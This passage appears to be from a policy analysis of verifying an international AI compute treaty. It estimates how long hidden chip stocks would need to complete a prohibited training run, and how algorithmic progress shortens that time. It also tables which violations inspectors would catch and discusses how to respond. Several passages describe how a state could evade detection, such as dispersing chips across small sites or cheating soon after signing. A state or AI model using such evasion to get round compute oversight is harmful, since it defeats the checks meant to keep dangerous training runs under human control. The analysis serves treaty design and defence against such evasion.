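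Without a treaty, each nuclear power can expand its forces openly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs. Each side could respond to the other's buildup with its own, but Gottemoeller warned in 2026 that Russia might move faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

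For compute, suppose State A has declared the full 1,000,000 reference-chip units it is allowed but has hidden another 50,000, perhaps by leaving them out of the opening inventory. The hidden stock would put State A 5 percent over its limit and provide as much compute as two and a half of its declared sites. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.6 billion.

If the treaty only caps each rival's total computing capacity, an extra 5 percent would hardly change the balance. The breach would be politically serious, but a rival could offset it with 50,000 units of its own, roughly two or three days of Nvidia's 2025 shipments.

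The result is different if the treaty prohibits large training runs. At 40 percent of rated speed, the hidden units could perform

50,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 1.978 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

To reach the invented threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they would need

10²⁶ ÷ (1.978 × 10¹⁹ × 86,400) = 58.5 days.

State A could thus complete a prohibited run in about two months while all its declared chips went on with lawful work.

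The hidden stock would matter much less if State A broke the treaty openly. Its million declared units could reach the threshold in 2.9 days, and the 50,000 hidden units would save only about three hours. Better searches for hidden chips would therefore help against a secret run but barely slow an open one, which needs a different safeguard.

### Growth in the world's compute

A hidden stock matters less if everyone else's compute is growing. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November 2026, it estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown even faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but expected that pace to slow.

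Suppose the world has 20 million reference-chip units and its total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. A hidden stock of 50,000 units would fall from 0.25 percent of the world's compute to less than 0.02 percent in three years. Chips that a state had hidden before a loose agreement would soon make little difference.

A fixed ceiling removes this protection. If State A and its main rival may each have 1,000,000 units, the hidden 50,000 will still equal 5 percent of either side's allowance three years later, except for any that fail. At the 5 percent yearly failure rate assumed earlier, about 43,000 would still work by then, unless State A could secretly replace the failed ones. Failures would therefore reduce the hidden share much more slowly than growth would.

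If the parties lowered the ceiling to 500,000 units each, the original 50,000 would rise to 10 percent of the ceiling. The Heritage Foundation argued in 2010 that cheating on nuclear weapons limits likewise offers more leverage as the permitted forces shrink. A compute treaty that starts with a generous limit and later reduces it should therefore strengthen its checks before each reduction.

### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

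As training methods improve, hidden chips become more useful even if State A never adds another. If, for illustration, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years.

| Years from now | World stock (millions of units) | Hidden units as a share of world stock | Hidden units as a share of State A's fixed limit | Time for 50,000 units to train the same model |
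|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.25% | 5% | 59 days |
| 1 | 50 | 0.10% | 5% | 29 days |
| 2 | 125 | 0.04% | 5% | 15 days |
| 3 | 313 | 0.02% | 5% | 7 days |

In the table, the world stock grows without limit and the hidden units do not wear out. If only 43,000 of the hidden units still worked after three years, they would need about nine days instead of seven.

The parties could calculate how large a hidden stock to tolerate from how much warning they need. If they wanted any secret run of this kind to take at least a year, they could tolerate about 8,000 hidden units today, but only 1,000 after three years of the assumed progress. To provide the same warning, inspectors would have to find ever smaller stocks, which are harder to detect.

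A treaty could lower its threshold for prohibited training runs each year, but this would not make hidden chips easier to find. It would also restrict more lawful work, and the parties would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so each side might underestimate what the other could do.

### Which violations partners would notice in time

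State A's partners would have the best chance of responding in time to violations that involve newly made chips. If 50,000 units left a packaging plant and did not reach their declared destination, the registry would show the gap within days of the missed arrival notice. State A would still have to install the chips and run them for two months, so its partners would have time to demand an explanation and stop further deliveries.

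They would have less chance of finding chips that State A had hidden before the treaty began. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 20 percent chance of discovering the hidden site in any given year. Over five years, they would have about a 67 percent chance, which might deter a state that wanted to keep a secret reserve for a long time. But during a single 58.5-day run, the chance would be only about 3.5 percent. For an even chance during the run, the yearly chance would have to be almost 99 percent.

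A state that intended to cheat would therefore do best to start soon after signing. This is a weakness in any plan to begin with an incomplete inventory and improve it gradually.

The following judgments assume the checks described earlier. The times are rough guesses, not measurements.

| Violation | Most likely sign | Likely time to notice | Enough warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting 50,000 new units | Missing arrival notice or serial numbers | Days to weeks | Probably |
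| Keeping 20,000 extra units at a declared site | Higher power use or an inspection | Weeks to more than a year | Sometimes |
| Hiding 50,000 old units at one site | Satellite images, power records or informants | Months to years | Only if partners find it before the run is well advanced |
| Hiding 50,000 old units at 50 small sites | Informants or unusual network traffic | Years, or never | Probably not |
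| Secretly using declared chips for a prohibited run | False records, power readings or network traffic | Days to months | Only with close monitoring of use |
| Expelling inspectors and using all declared chips | The expulsion itself | At once | No, if the run takes 2.9 days |

Fifty thousand units in one place would fill about 275 GB200 racks and draw roughly 33 megawatts, so analysts might well find the building. If State A split them across 50 sites, each site would need only five or six racks and less than a megawatt. State A would have to train across slow connections and might lose some efficiency, but the units would be much harder to find.

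### Responding to a violation

The parties should start with requests for information, since many apparent violations will be clerical errors or broken equipment. State A could produce a missing chip's records or admit inspectors to the suspicious building. START's joint commission often took years over such questions. A compute treaty would need deadlines of hours for a first answer and days for access, because even a week is a significant part of a two-month training run.

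If State A refused, its partners could stop chip deliveries, suspend their own limits or withdraw. Stopping deliveries would prevent the hidden stock from growing, but it would not slow a run using chips State A already had. A partner could also threaten sabotage or attack, but it would first have to find the chips and might start a war over a mistaken accusation.

A rival that only wanted to preserve the balance could respond by training a similar model, which would take about three days if it had a million units and comparable skills. Missile treaties worked in a similar way. Schneider cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States could increase its deployed strategic warheads to 3,500 for only $100 million. Even a late response of this kind can offset a violation.

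Matching a violation makes no sense if the treaty exists because the model itself is dangerous, since two states would then have the model instead of one. Destroying the chips would not undo the violation either, because State A would still have copies of the model. Members of such a treaty therefore have to detect the run early enough to agree on a response and carry it out before the run ends.
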